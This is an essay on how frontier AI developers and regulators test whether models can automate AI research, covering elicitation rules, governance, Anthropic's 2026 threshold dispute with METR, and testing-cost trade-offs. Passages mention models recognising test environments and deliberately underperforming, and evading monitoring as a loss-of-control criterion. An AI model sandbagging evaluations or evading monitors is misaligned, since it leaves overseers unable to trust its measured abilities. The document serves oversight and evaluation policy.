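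Google DeepMind's policy does mention inference compute. The company seeks to apply "appropriate" amounts of it, along with scaffolding and other improvements, to assess the systems that people are likely to build with the model. Google decides what amount is appropriate, although the choice of compute budget changed AISI's estimate of frontier models' time horizon on hacking tasks sevenfold.

For misuse, Google accepts that attackers may put far more effort into elicitation than its evaluators do. For machine-learning research, however, it doesn't expect any other group to try significantly harder than Google itself, so it may judge the research levels partly from how much AI is speeding up its own work.

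It is reasonable to use engineers' daily experience with a model as evidence, because they will try more set-ups than a test team could. However, that experience covers only the methods they have used, and a rival could find a better one. Outsiders also can't check the conclusion without seeing Google's internal data.

Anthropic now promises only to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations. The previous version of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), required tests on models without safety training that could hide dangerous abilities, and with at least basic fine-tuning to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. Evaluators also had to consider the scaffolding, further fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use, and check that failures came from the model, not the test.

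The 2025 version also required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Under the current version, the research threshold counts as met if Anthropic determines that it is, so inconclusive evidence no longer necessarily means treating the threshold as crossed.

Even the old clause did not fully suit research automation, because it allowed for later improvements only if they were "widely accessible". That excluded methods that needed confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure, both of which a company automating its own research would have.

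### Why Anthropic gave up its numerical rules

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required evaluators to use 1% of compute for elicitation and keep a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the danger level. Anthropic replaced these rules in October 2024, saying that fixed methods go out of date and that the science was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

Anthropic's later policy called for a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with better algorithms. If a model's effective compute grew fourfold before its next test, a sixfold buffer would leave a factor of only 1.5 for improvements that effective compute doesn't capture. Most of the individual enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied gave a larger gain than that.

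A numerical requirement made lapses much easier to spot than they would be under a promise of "significant effort." Anthropic (2026) records in its public log of policy changes that its early tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that some tests lacked basic elicitation such as chain-of-thought prompting or picking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and began tracking such gaps.

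The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* judged earlier versions of the OpenAI and Anthropic policies useful overall, but underspecified and not conservative enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed full elicitation among the elements that company policies shared. It predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, which removed the clause that best fit that description.

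### Who decides that a test was good enough

All three companies make the final decision internally. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results. If the automated test results stay below levels set in advance, the group may conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper investigation. OpenAI's senior leaders can reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

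OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it decides that a model warrants deeper testing and when this is feasible. According to the critique of its red line, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 documentation with no outside evaluators. This is a serious gap because the milestone's definition already leaves OpenAI much room for judgement.

Google's framework refers to "the appropriate governance function" and describes its governance structure in one short paragraph. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the latest version an improvement overall but calls the description of governance thin. It also criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

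Anthropic has more formal checks, but they apply unevenly. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can request an external review. At least 200 employees must receive the full report. External reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, which asks them to publish comments within 30 days.

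Anthropic must commission a full external review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. A finding that no model has crossed it therefore does not require this review, even though that finding is the most vulnerable to weak elicitation. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but this check does not cover whether its conclusions were right.

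### When companies test again and what margin they keep

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use, so a negative finding may understate the model's capabilities. OpenAI promises to take this into account, watch for new elicitation methods and reassess its tests as needed. The framework doesn't set the size of a safety margin or a date for the next test.

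A critic replies in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that tests give lower bounds, but the whole point is to find an upper bound. The objection is right about OpenAI's decision, since the company can leave a trigger unused only if it concludes that the model is below the threshold.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, gives a partial answer. It repeats the lower-bound statement, but adds that some tests can help rule out a threshold even if passing them wouldn't prove that the model had reached it. This makes sense if the tests are easier than the milestone. A well-elicited model that can't repair a simple training script probably can't run a whole research project, but a model that can repair it may still be far from running one. Failing an easy test doesn't help rule out the milestone, though, if the model failed only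 because its scaffold was broken.

The same document refers to "appropriate safety margins". For example, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. This is a real safeguard, but OpenAI decides case by case how much doubt is enough to trigger it.

Google DeepMind has a more explicit margin because it sets alert thresholds slightly below the milestone, so that an alert should come before a model crosses the milestone between assessments. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the thresholds. If a model reaches a threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the milestone, Google may raise the threshold. This could be a sensible correction to a test that turned out too easy or a way to postpone the response, and no outsider has to approve it.

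Suppose a model fails a test in March and somebody builds a much better scaffold for it in June. OpenAI's rules cover new agent systems that substantially advance the frontier, including significant ones used only inside the company, so the June scaffold could require a new assessment. Google's rules for retesting focus on new versions of the model. Google checks these after further training and does a full assessment if their abilities have grown enough, but its rules don't list a new scaffold around the same weights as a reason to retest.

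Google extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). These reviews begin after a model has reached the relevant capability level, so they don't check a finding that a model is still below it.

Under its current schedule, Anthropic would publish a new Risk Report within six months of the last one. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater research or misalignment risks than those it has already analysed. The 2025 policy covered the June scaffold more directly, because it required a new comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated.

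That interval was three months until October 2024, when Anthropic lengthened it to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. One set of tests had finished three days late, and the extra time had improved it. The longer interval requires a larger margin, but the policy did not set one.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) has more detailed elicitation rules than any of the three company policies. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models.

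The chapter requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and that minimises the risk of both under-elicitation and deliberate underperformance. Its examples of elicitation include changing the test-time compute, scaffolding and tools, writing better prompts and fine-tuning the model. At a minimum, a company's elicitation has to match what relevant attackers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. This last requirement matters for research automation because, if a company plans to run a model in its own research scaffold, a test in a much weaker one would not match the expected use.

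Under the Code, evaluators also need enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and reruns, and engineers who can find software bugs or refusals that lower the score. They should have suitable access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests 20 business days as adequate time for most evaluations, twice what METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. METR (2025) wrote an example company framework to fit the Code, with separate headings for qualified teams, adequate resources and independent assessors.

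Companies must also keep a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, but the Code gives no figure for either. The Code also requires independent external evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

The Code's main weakness for a research milestone is that it doesn't define one. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk and leaves companies to set their own risk levels. OpenAI puts self-improvement under "loss of control", which has three levels. To reach the second, a model must roughly match an expert on complex, sustained work and be able to evade monitoring reliably. A model that could automate research but couldn't reliably evade monitoring would not clearly qualify.

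OpenAI's document also applies mainly to models it has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks from circumventing oversight, though a company could automate much of its research with a model it never releases. For covered models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its report to the authorities, and it need not do so if the model's abilities have not materially changed. OpenAI could miss a material change if its elicitation is weak.

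### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess dangerous capabilities, use outside evaluators and manage risks from internal use. Every three months by default, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law sets no elicitation standard, such as a required scaffold, budget or amount of fine-tuning, and has no research automation milestone.

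SB 53 can still give a company's promises legal force, because a developer can be penalized for not following its own framework. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose. It includes the lower-bound statement and the reference to safety margins, but the promise to use the best available scaffolds appears only in the Preparedness Framework. California may therefore be unable to enforce OpenAI's clearest commitment on elicitation.

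GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that company policies served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. Such laws can enforce a company's good commitments but can't make up for missing ones. Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents, so dropping the clause from its main policy did not release it from the EU Code.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026). The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would also have required developers to test whether more computing resources, modifications or other software could make a model more dangerous, which would have covered several of the levers discussed here. Amendments agreed with the governor that December remodelled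 the Act on SB 53, which has no such requirement.

The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit requirement does not itself set an elicitation standard. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, they will have little to examine on elicitation when the framework doesn't cover it.

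### Who does the testing

Company staff run most of the tests that these policies require. Government institutes such as AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models, largely under voluntary agreements. The European Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, under the AI Act. But strong elicitation depends on the evaluators' scaffolds and budgets as well as their access.

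In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began placing independent evaluators inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that six METR staff had received employee-like access, and compares them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

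OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce taking part. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, each within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. The stated subjects are alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so the assessments may not cover how well a model can do AI research.

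Neither company has announced a general right for these evaluators to fine-tune its models. Anthropic's employee-like access could well include internal scaffolds, since employees use them, but fine-tuning a frontier model takes accelerators and engineers' time. At OpenAI, access to internal scaffolds and fine-tuning would depend on the agreed scope. The published headings of its protocol cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, but none mentions fine-tuning or a computing budget.

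Embedded evaluators could still make a negative finding more reliable without training anything themselves. OpenAI's protocol includes discussions with employees, who know which scaffolds and training methods have worked best. An evaluator who can question them directly relies less on company assurances like those METR had to accept in 2025, and is more likely to learn whether a test left out a method.

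## Anthropic's 2026 finding that its threshold had not been met

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had not met its research automation threshold. METR staff had just begun working inside the company with the access described above, and in November they published their own view of that finding. Less than a week later, Anthropic declared the threshold met.

### The threshold in dispute

The dispute was over whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, not whether a model could replace Anthropic's researchers. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the July version of the policy sets the baseline for the doubling at the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and it excludes speed-ups from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

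Anthropic treats the threshold as an early warning. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic worries most about a year in which automated research has the same effect as scaling up AI between a thousand and ten billion times. A doubled pace is far short of that, so Anthropic could miss the crossing and still be right that the immediate danger was low. But it had planned to finish several protections by the time it reached the threshold, including ambitious security projects and complete logs of critical AI development work. If it recognized the crossing late, those protections could be late too.

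### February: the right conclusion on weak evidence

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Anthropic found that the model could do long software tasks to a high standard but was "far from" able to fully automate research and development in key fields. It rated the risk "very low". The section on automated research took up five of the report's roughly 100 pages. Much of the section's evidence was not public, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out. The unpublished evidence included internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey on how people used the model.

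METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and its own earlier research had found that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no" when it summarised the results.

One blank answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose ten randomly chosen employees say that the model could not replace a researcher, and an eleventh leaves the question blank. By the arithmetic used earlier for failed runs, up to 26% of all staff could still believe that it could. Counting the blank as a "no" lowers that bound to 24%, but if the eleventh person thought that the model could replace a researcher, the bound would be 36%.

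METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before it could automate all of it. A model that is far from able to replace the staff might still make them much faster, and a survey about replacement would not measure that speedup.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 came out: its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. The lack of public reports is weak evidence about internal research, which a company need not publicise. METR's tests are better evidence, but Anthropic did not have them when it released the model.

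### August: saturated tests and CoBench

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covered its models as of 15 July and used a research threshold that Anthropic had reworded since February. Anthropic again concluded that it had not met the threshold. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was less confident this time, and its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic's risk rating was now "low". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged. Mowshowitz notes that a substantial number of engineers thought Claude could replace junior employees within several months.

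Its older tests were saturated, so Anthropic introduced CoBench, a set of real problems from inside the company that its staff had already solved. The model has to find the root cause of each problem. A problem might involve a training run that went wrong for reasons that took engineers days to work out. Anthropic left out the problems that Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model in April, could diagnose reliably.

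Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the remaining problems, and the newer Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. An unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic sets 85% as the score at which a model could fully substitute for its research staff.

Mythos Preview beat its successor, Mythos 5, even though the selection put it at a disadvantage, so either the scores are noisy or Mythos 5 was worse at this kind of work. The size of Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 is also hard to judge. It was 12.5 points on CoBench, but only about a month's worth of progress on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Mowshowitz guesses that AECI underrates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal work and did not give it a wide range of general skills.

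Mowshowitz's description of CoBench includes no token budget, scaffold, list of tools or number of attempts. These could make a large difference to a gap of 22 points. If Model 2 had a 62.8% chance on every problem, two independent attempts would produce at least one correct diagnosis with probability

1 − (1 − 0.628)² ≈ 86%

That is just above Anthropic's mark, though the gain would be smaller if some problems were much harder than others. An engineer can often tell which diagnosis is correct by applying the fix and checking whether the fault disappears. A mark of 85% therefore means little unless the set-up is stated.

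Passing the mark would not prove that a model could replace researchers, either, because CoBench tests whether a model can explain a problem that somebody has already noticed and whose answer is known. The agents that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested could do all the engineering for a research project and still make no substantial progress on its central question.

### What the public version left out

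CoBench addresses replacement, so Anthropic needed separate evidence on the pace of progress. On AECI, its Opus models followed the earlier trend, while the Mythos models were several months ahead of it. Anthropic believed that AI assistance had not caused the Mythos jump, so the jump would not count towards the threshold.

In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

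The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but a reader who saw only that wording could easily have thought Anthropic was comfortably below the threshold.

Anthropic repeated its negative finding in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It judged that the model was still well below Anthropic's human researchers and that its effect on research speed was in line with current trends. Anthropic described METR's external testing as consistent with this, but the testing was less independent than the word "external" suggests. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR added a few tests of its own over ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

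### November: METR's assessment

For its longer investigation, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

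METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimates vary a good deal with the data and the analysis:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
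| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |

Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised an earlier AECI estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With only the public models, the data could also fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Outsiders who tracked only released models would therefore have had a weaker case that the pace had changed.

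The threshold also requires AI to be a plausible cause of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

Readers can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Cotra notes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause, and Mowshowitz notes that they cover its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was still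 able to publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the matter.

On the same day, METR published its assessment of the August finding, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment and wrote in a personal capacity, went further and judged that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

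### How much a doubled pace implies

Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods, and AI labour mainly speeds up the methods. If better methods normally supply a share s of progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, then doubling the total requires methods to improve f times as fast, where

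(1 − s) + s × f = 2

If s is between a half and two-thirds, f is between 2.5 and 3, which matches the range Cotra gives. Cotra then widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Finding better methods takes compute for experiments as well as labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, a two- to threefold gain in methods requires labour to speed up by the square of that gain, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find as research advances.

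Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with the tenfold estimate, though METR's criticism of the calibration of staff surveys applies here too. Cotra calls that estimate very uncertain. If it is roughly right, Anthropic's early warning comes at about the researcher speed-up that METR was trying to rule out when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025.

### Anthropic changes its finding

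Just before METR's publication, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it filed an amendment saying it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

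A day earlier, Anthropic had said in a document on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

### How much of the disagreement was about elicitation

Poor elicitation probably explains little of the difference between August and November. METR examined some of the same internal figures as Anthropic and interpreted them differently. It did not find a better scaffold that let the July models do something Anthropic had missed. Anthropic had also already conceded in its private report that the pace might have doubled.

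Elicitation could still affect the estimated pace, because AECI is built from test scores. AISI's hacking results showed a steeper trend with larger token budgets, so tests with small budgets could understate recent progress. Weak elicitation of older models would instead make later progress look faster. One of METR's explanations for the lower all-developer figure is that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would have the same effect. Because the estimate is 1.9 and the threshold is 2, a modest error could change the answer.

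The threshold's definition mattered more. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, while the threshold refers to overall progress, and much of researchers' work is not well specified. The July policy also counted expected progress, and Anthropic did not make clear in its November explanation whether its expectations had risen since August or it was now giving them more weight.

By November, the data also included three more months of results and more internal models, all from the period when progress seemed to be speeding up. Anthropic's August judgement could have been reasonable at the time, even if later evidence made it harder to defend.

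Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 policies differ on what to do when the evidence does not settle whether a threshold has been met. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 gives close to even odds that the true figure is above 2. The 2025 policy would have required Anthropic to show that it was far enough below the threshold, and a central estimate just under 2 would not have met that standard. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic could treat the threshold as unmet until it decided otherwise. If the pace had doubled by 15 July, the declaration came nearly four months late, and in that time Anthropic would have made about as much progress as it previously made in eight months.

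## How much effort governments should require

A government that writes a research automation trigger into law must decide how much doubt to accept when a company reports that its models have not crossed the milestone. More elicitation reduces the doubt, but it costs money and can set off the trigger too early. The probabilities and costs in the calculations that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often tests of research ability miss a model that has crossed a milestone.

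### How much doubt a negative finding leaves

Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed the milestone, and the test misses 40% of crossings but never gives a false alarm. Out of 100 such models, 20 have crossed, and the test clears eight of them along with the 80 that have not. So 8 of the 88 cleared models, or about 9%, have crossed. Bayes' rule gives the general formula, where q is the chance of a crossing before the test and m is the miss rate:

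chance that a cleared model has crossed = qm / (qm + 1 − q)

If better elicitation cuts the miss rate to 15%, the remaining doubt falls to 3 in 83, or about 4%.

| Chance of a crossing before the test | Doubt left by a 40% miss rate | Doubt left by a 15% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 9.1% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 28.6% | 13.0% |

How likely a model seemed to have crossed the milestone before it was tested matters as much as the test. If that chance was 50%, a negative result with good elicitation leaves more doubt than a negative result with poor elicitation would if the chance was 20%. As models get closer to the milestone, a test that was good enough last year may no longer be.

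Evaluators rarely give their conclusions as numbers. METR judged it "unlikely" that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, and that word could mean a 4% or a 29% chance. A government might well respond differently to the two, so it should ask evaluators for a probability.

### When better testing is worth the cost

A late trigger does harm L, a false alarm costs F, and the test itself costs C. If f is the chance that the test sets off the trigger for a model that has not crossed, the expected cost of relying on the test is

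q × m × L + (1 − q) × f × F + C

Suppose a late trigger does $1 billion of harm and a false alarm costs $50 million. A quick test costs $100,000, misses 40% of crossings and gives no false alarms. A thorough test costs $2.1 million, misses 15% of crossings and gives a false alarm for 5% of models that have not crossed. With the same 20% starting chance that the model has crossed, the expected cost is about $80 million with the quick test and $34 million with the thorough one.

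The thorough test adds $2 million in testing and $2 million in expected false alarms per model, and it catches 5 more crossings per 100 models. It is therefore worth using if a late trigger does more than $80 million of harm, which is only 1.6 times the cost of a false alarm.

Officials also have to decide whether to act despite a negative finding. If acting early would prevent all the harm, it makes sense when the remaining doubt multiplied by L is greater than F. This requires L to be more than 11 times F after the quick test and more than about 26 times F after the thorough test. In the example, L is 20 times F, so officials should act despite a negative finding from the quick test but can wait after one from the thorough test.

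People who disagree about AI policy often disagree about this ratio. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time for an international agreement. No realistic test would reassure someone who thinks the danger is that great. Someone who thinks delay does nearly as much harm as a late warning would wait after either test. The quality of a negative finding matters most to governments whose views fall between these positions.

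### Five possible requirements

A law can't specify a miss rate that nobody has measured, so it has to specify what evaluators must do. The table compares five ways to write that requirement.

| Requirement | What it catches | Main cost | How a company could game it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum budget | Runs that would fail only for lack of tokens | Predictable spending on each test | Spend the budget in a poor scaffold | Any auditor with usage records |
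| Parity with the best set-up used inside the company | Missing tools, weak scaffolds, lack of fine-tuning | Secure access for evaluators | Leave the best methods out of the declared set-up | Evaluators working inside the company |
| Testing until the capability curve flattens | Gains from more tokens or attempts | No limit in advance | Choose a scaffold that levels off early | Anyone with the data from the runs |
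| Spending equal to the human labour replaced | Automation that would save the company money | Rises with task length and wages | Assume low wages | An auditor with pay and usage records |
| Safety margin with scheduled retests | Gains made after the test | Repeated tests and earlier triggers | Assume small gains | A regulator for the dates, experts for the margin |

**A fixed minimum budget** is the simplest of these to enforce, but the right figure changes quickly. If a law had copied AISI's old limit of 2.5 million tokens for short hacking tasks, frontier models' measured horizon would have been about a seventh of their horizon with 50 million tokens. An agency would need the power to raise the figure without new legislation. Setting a budget also doesn't guarantee that agents will use it. The agents that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested on open-ended research stopped with more than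 half of their API budget unspent.

**Parity with the company's best set-up** suits research automation best because the company's own staff would be the ones using the model. A company with a poor internal set-up would get a low score, but it couldn't automate its research with that set-up either. The rule would have to cover the scaffold, tools, fine-tuned versions, number of agents and usual spending. Most of this already exists, so the company would have little to build. But the company could still describe a widely used scaffold as its best while one team kept a better one, so evaluators need to be able to question staff.

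Giving evaluators these methods risks spreading them. Critics of public evaluation work say that evaluators create false confidence if they elicit badly and publish techniques that speed up capability research if they elicit well. One reply is that companies already put far more effort into elicitation than evaluators do, at least for coding, which earns them money. A company would therefore learn little about its own models from a parity rule. The risk is greater if a law requires evaluators to find new methods, especially for open-ended research, where companies may have done less elicitation.

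Evaluators can limit the spread of these methods by working on the company's premises and publishing the score but not the scaffold. But secrecy makes the finding harder for outsiders to check, as it did when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

**Testing until the curve flattens** removes the need to choose a budget but can become expensive. Suppose the budget for each run of a week-long project starts at $300, the earlier estimate for 250 million tokens. After five doublings, a run costs $9,600 and a set of 30 projects costs $288,000. The curve may still be rising at that point, as AISI's curves for hacking tasks were at 50 million tokens. A law would therefore need a spending cap as well as a stopping rule.

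More attempts and more tuning also make it more likely that a model will pass without being useful for real research. According to a one-line summary in METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent agents' code changes that passed one benchmark's automatic tests. A trigger based on those tests would count the rejected changes as successes.

Stricter scoring is a better remedy than weaker elicitation, which would also hide real ability. Reviewers could judge complete research results blind, as in the Model M example. Some of the rejected code might also improve with better elicitation. METR warns that benchmark scores can overstate how useful agents are "without more elicitation or human feedback".

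**Matching the cost of human labour** would automatically give longer tasks larger budgets. At the $4,000 per week assumed in the Model M example, 30 week-long projects would cost $120,000. But a researcher paid $1 million a year costs about $20,000 a week, which would raise the total to $600,000. The law would have to specify whose pay counts and whether to include the cost of accelerators. Under Anthropic's threshold, a model could cost up to five times as much as the staff it replaces and still cross, so a test that stopped at equal cost could miss a crossing. The budget should therefore be based on the milestone's cost condition.

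Few small evaluators could pay these sums for every new model. A levy on large developers could fund the tests without making an evaluator depend on the company it is testing, and companies could supply tokens and accelerators. The law would also have to make someone responsible for checking whether a model has crossed the threshold. METR says that its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

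**A margin with scheduled retests** is the only one of the five that allows for improvements made after a test, but it can't correct a test that used a broken scaffold. Retests should happen after major changes to the scaffold or the training method as well as on fixed dates.

These requirements work best together, with parity as the main rule, supported by a minimum budget to prevent token shortages, a spending cap based on the milestone's own cost condition, and retests to catch later gains. Four rounds a year, each with 30 projects at $4,000 per project, would cost $480,000, plus the pay of evaluators and reviewers. A government that can't place evaluators inside the company can't enforce parity and would need a larger margin.

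### Measuring the research itself

Instead of setting tasks, a government could look for signs that AI is already changing how companies do research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes direct evidence from inside companies. Models also saturate benchmarks quickly. On one test of reproducing research results, they went from about 20% success in 2024 to saturation 15 months later.

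Watching real work avoids much of the elicitation problem, because staff already have strong reasons to get as much as they can from a model. It also avoids artificial test environments. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, in which recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because an environment looked fake. A model that can recognise a capability test could deliberately underperform on it.

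Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Several of them need only records that a company could already keep:

| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute as a share of research spending | The share rises | The company bought more chips |
| How the company divides its compute | More goes to running models internally | Staff are using AI on other work |
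| Number and seniority of researchers | Headcount falls | The company is cutting costs |
| How researchers spend their time | Less time goes to coding and experiments | Managers changed their duties |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | The list grows | The company has become less careful |

For example, a company that spends $9 billion on research compute and $1 billion on researchers has a compute share of 90%. If it doubles its compute and keeps the same staff, the share rises to about 95%, even if AI does no more of the work. Chan and colleagues accept that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and recommend using several together.

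One proposal is for governments to collect the sensitive metrics confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide the fact that only one company had automated its research, so a trigger that applies to individual companies needs figures from each of them.

Experiments can measure more directly how much AI speeds up researchers, but the usual design, which compares developers working with and without AI, is getting harder to run. METR (2026) found that its sample was probably missing the most active users of AI, mainly because developers now expected so much help from it. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Some developers also chose different kinds of tasks when they had AI agents, which makes it hard to compare the time saved.

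In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reported a pilot that avoids both problems. Participants each had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

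This was a pilot on one task with a measurable result, so it doesn't show that Fable 5 makes research in general 1.8 times as fast. It also compares two models that might both be far from working alone. Chan and colleagues recommend testing AI-only teams as well. If an AI working alone did as well as a person and an AI together, the person would be adding little, and that result would be much closer to the milestone of research without human help.

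Such studies can be fairly cheap. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes timing engineers with the latest AI on about 50 tasks and comparing the results with estimates of how long the work would take without it. If the tasks take an hour each on average, the cost is roughly $10,000 for each new model, or perhaps ten times that with experts in AI research. But unlike METR's design, this one depends on estimates of unaided time, and these could be badly wrong, which would make the measured speed-up wrong too.

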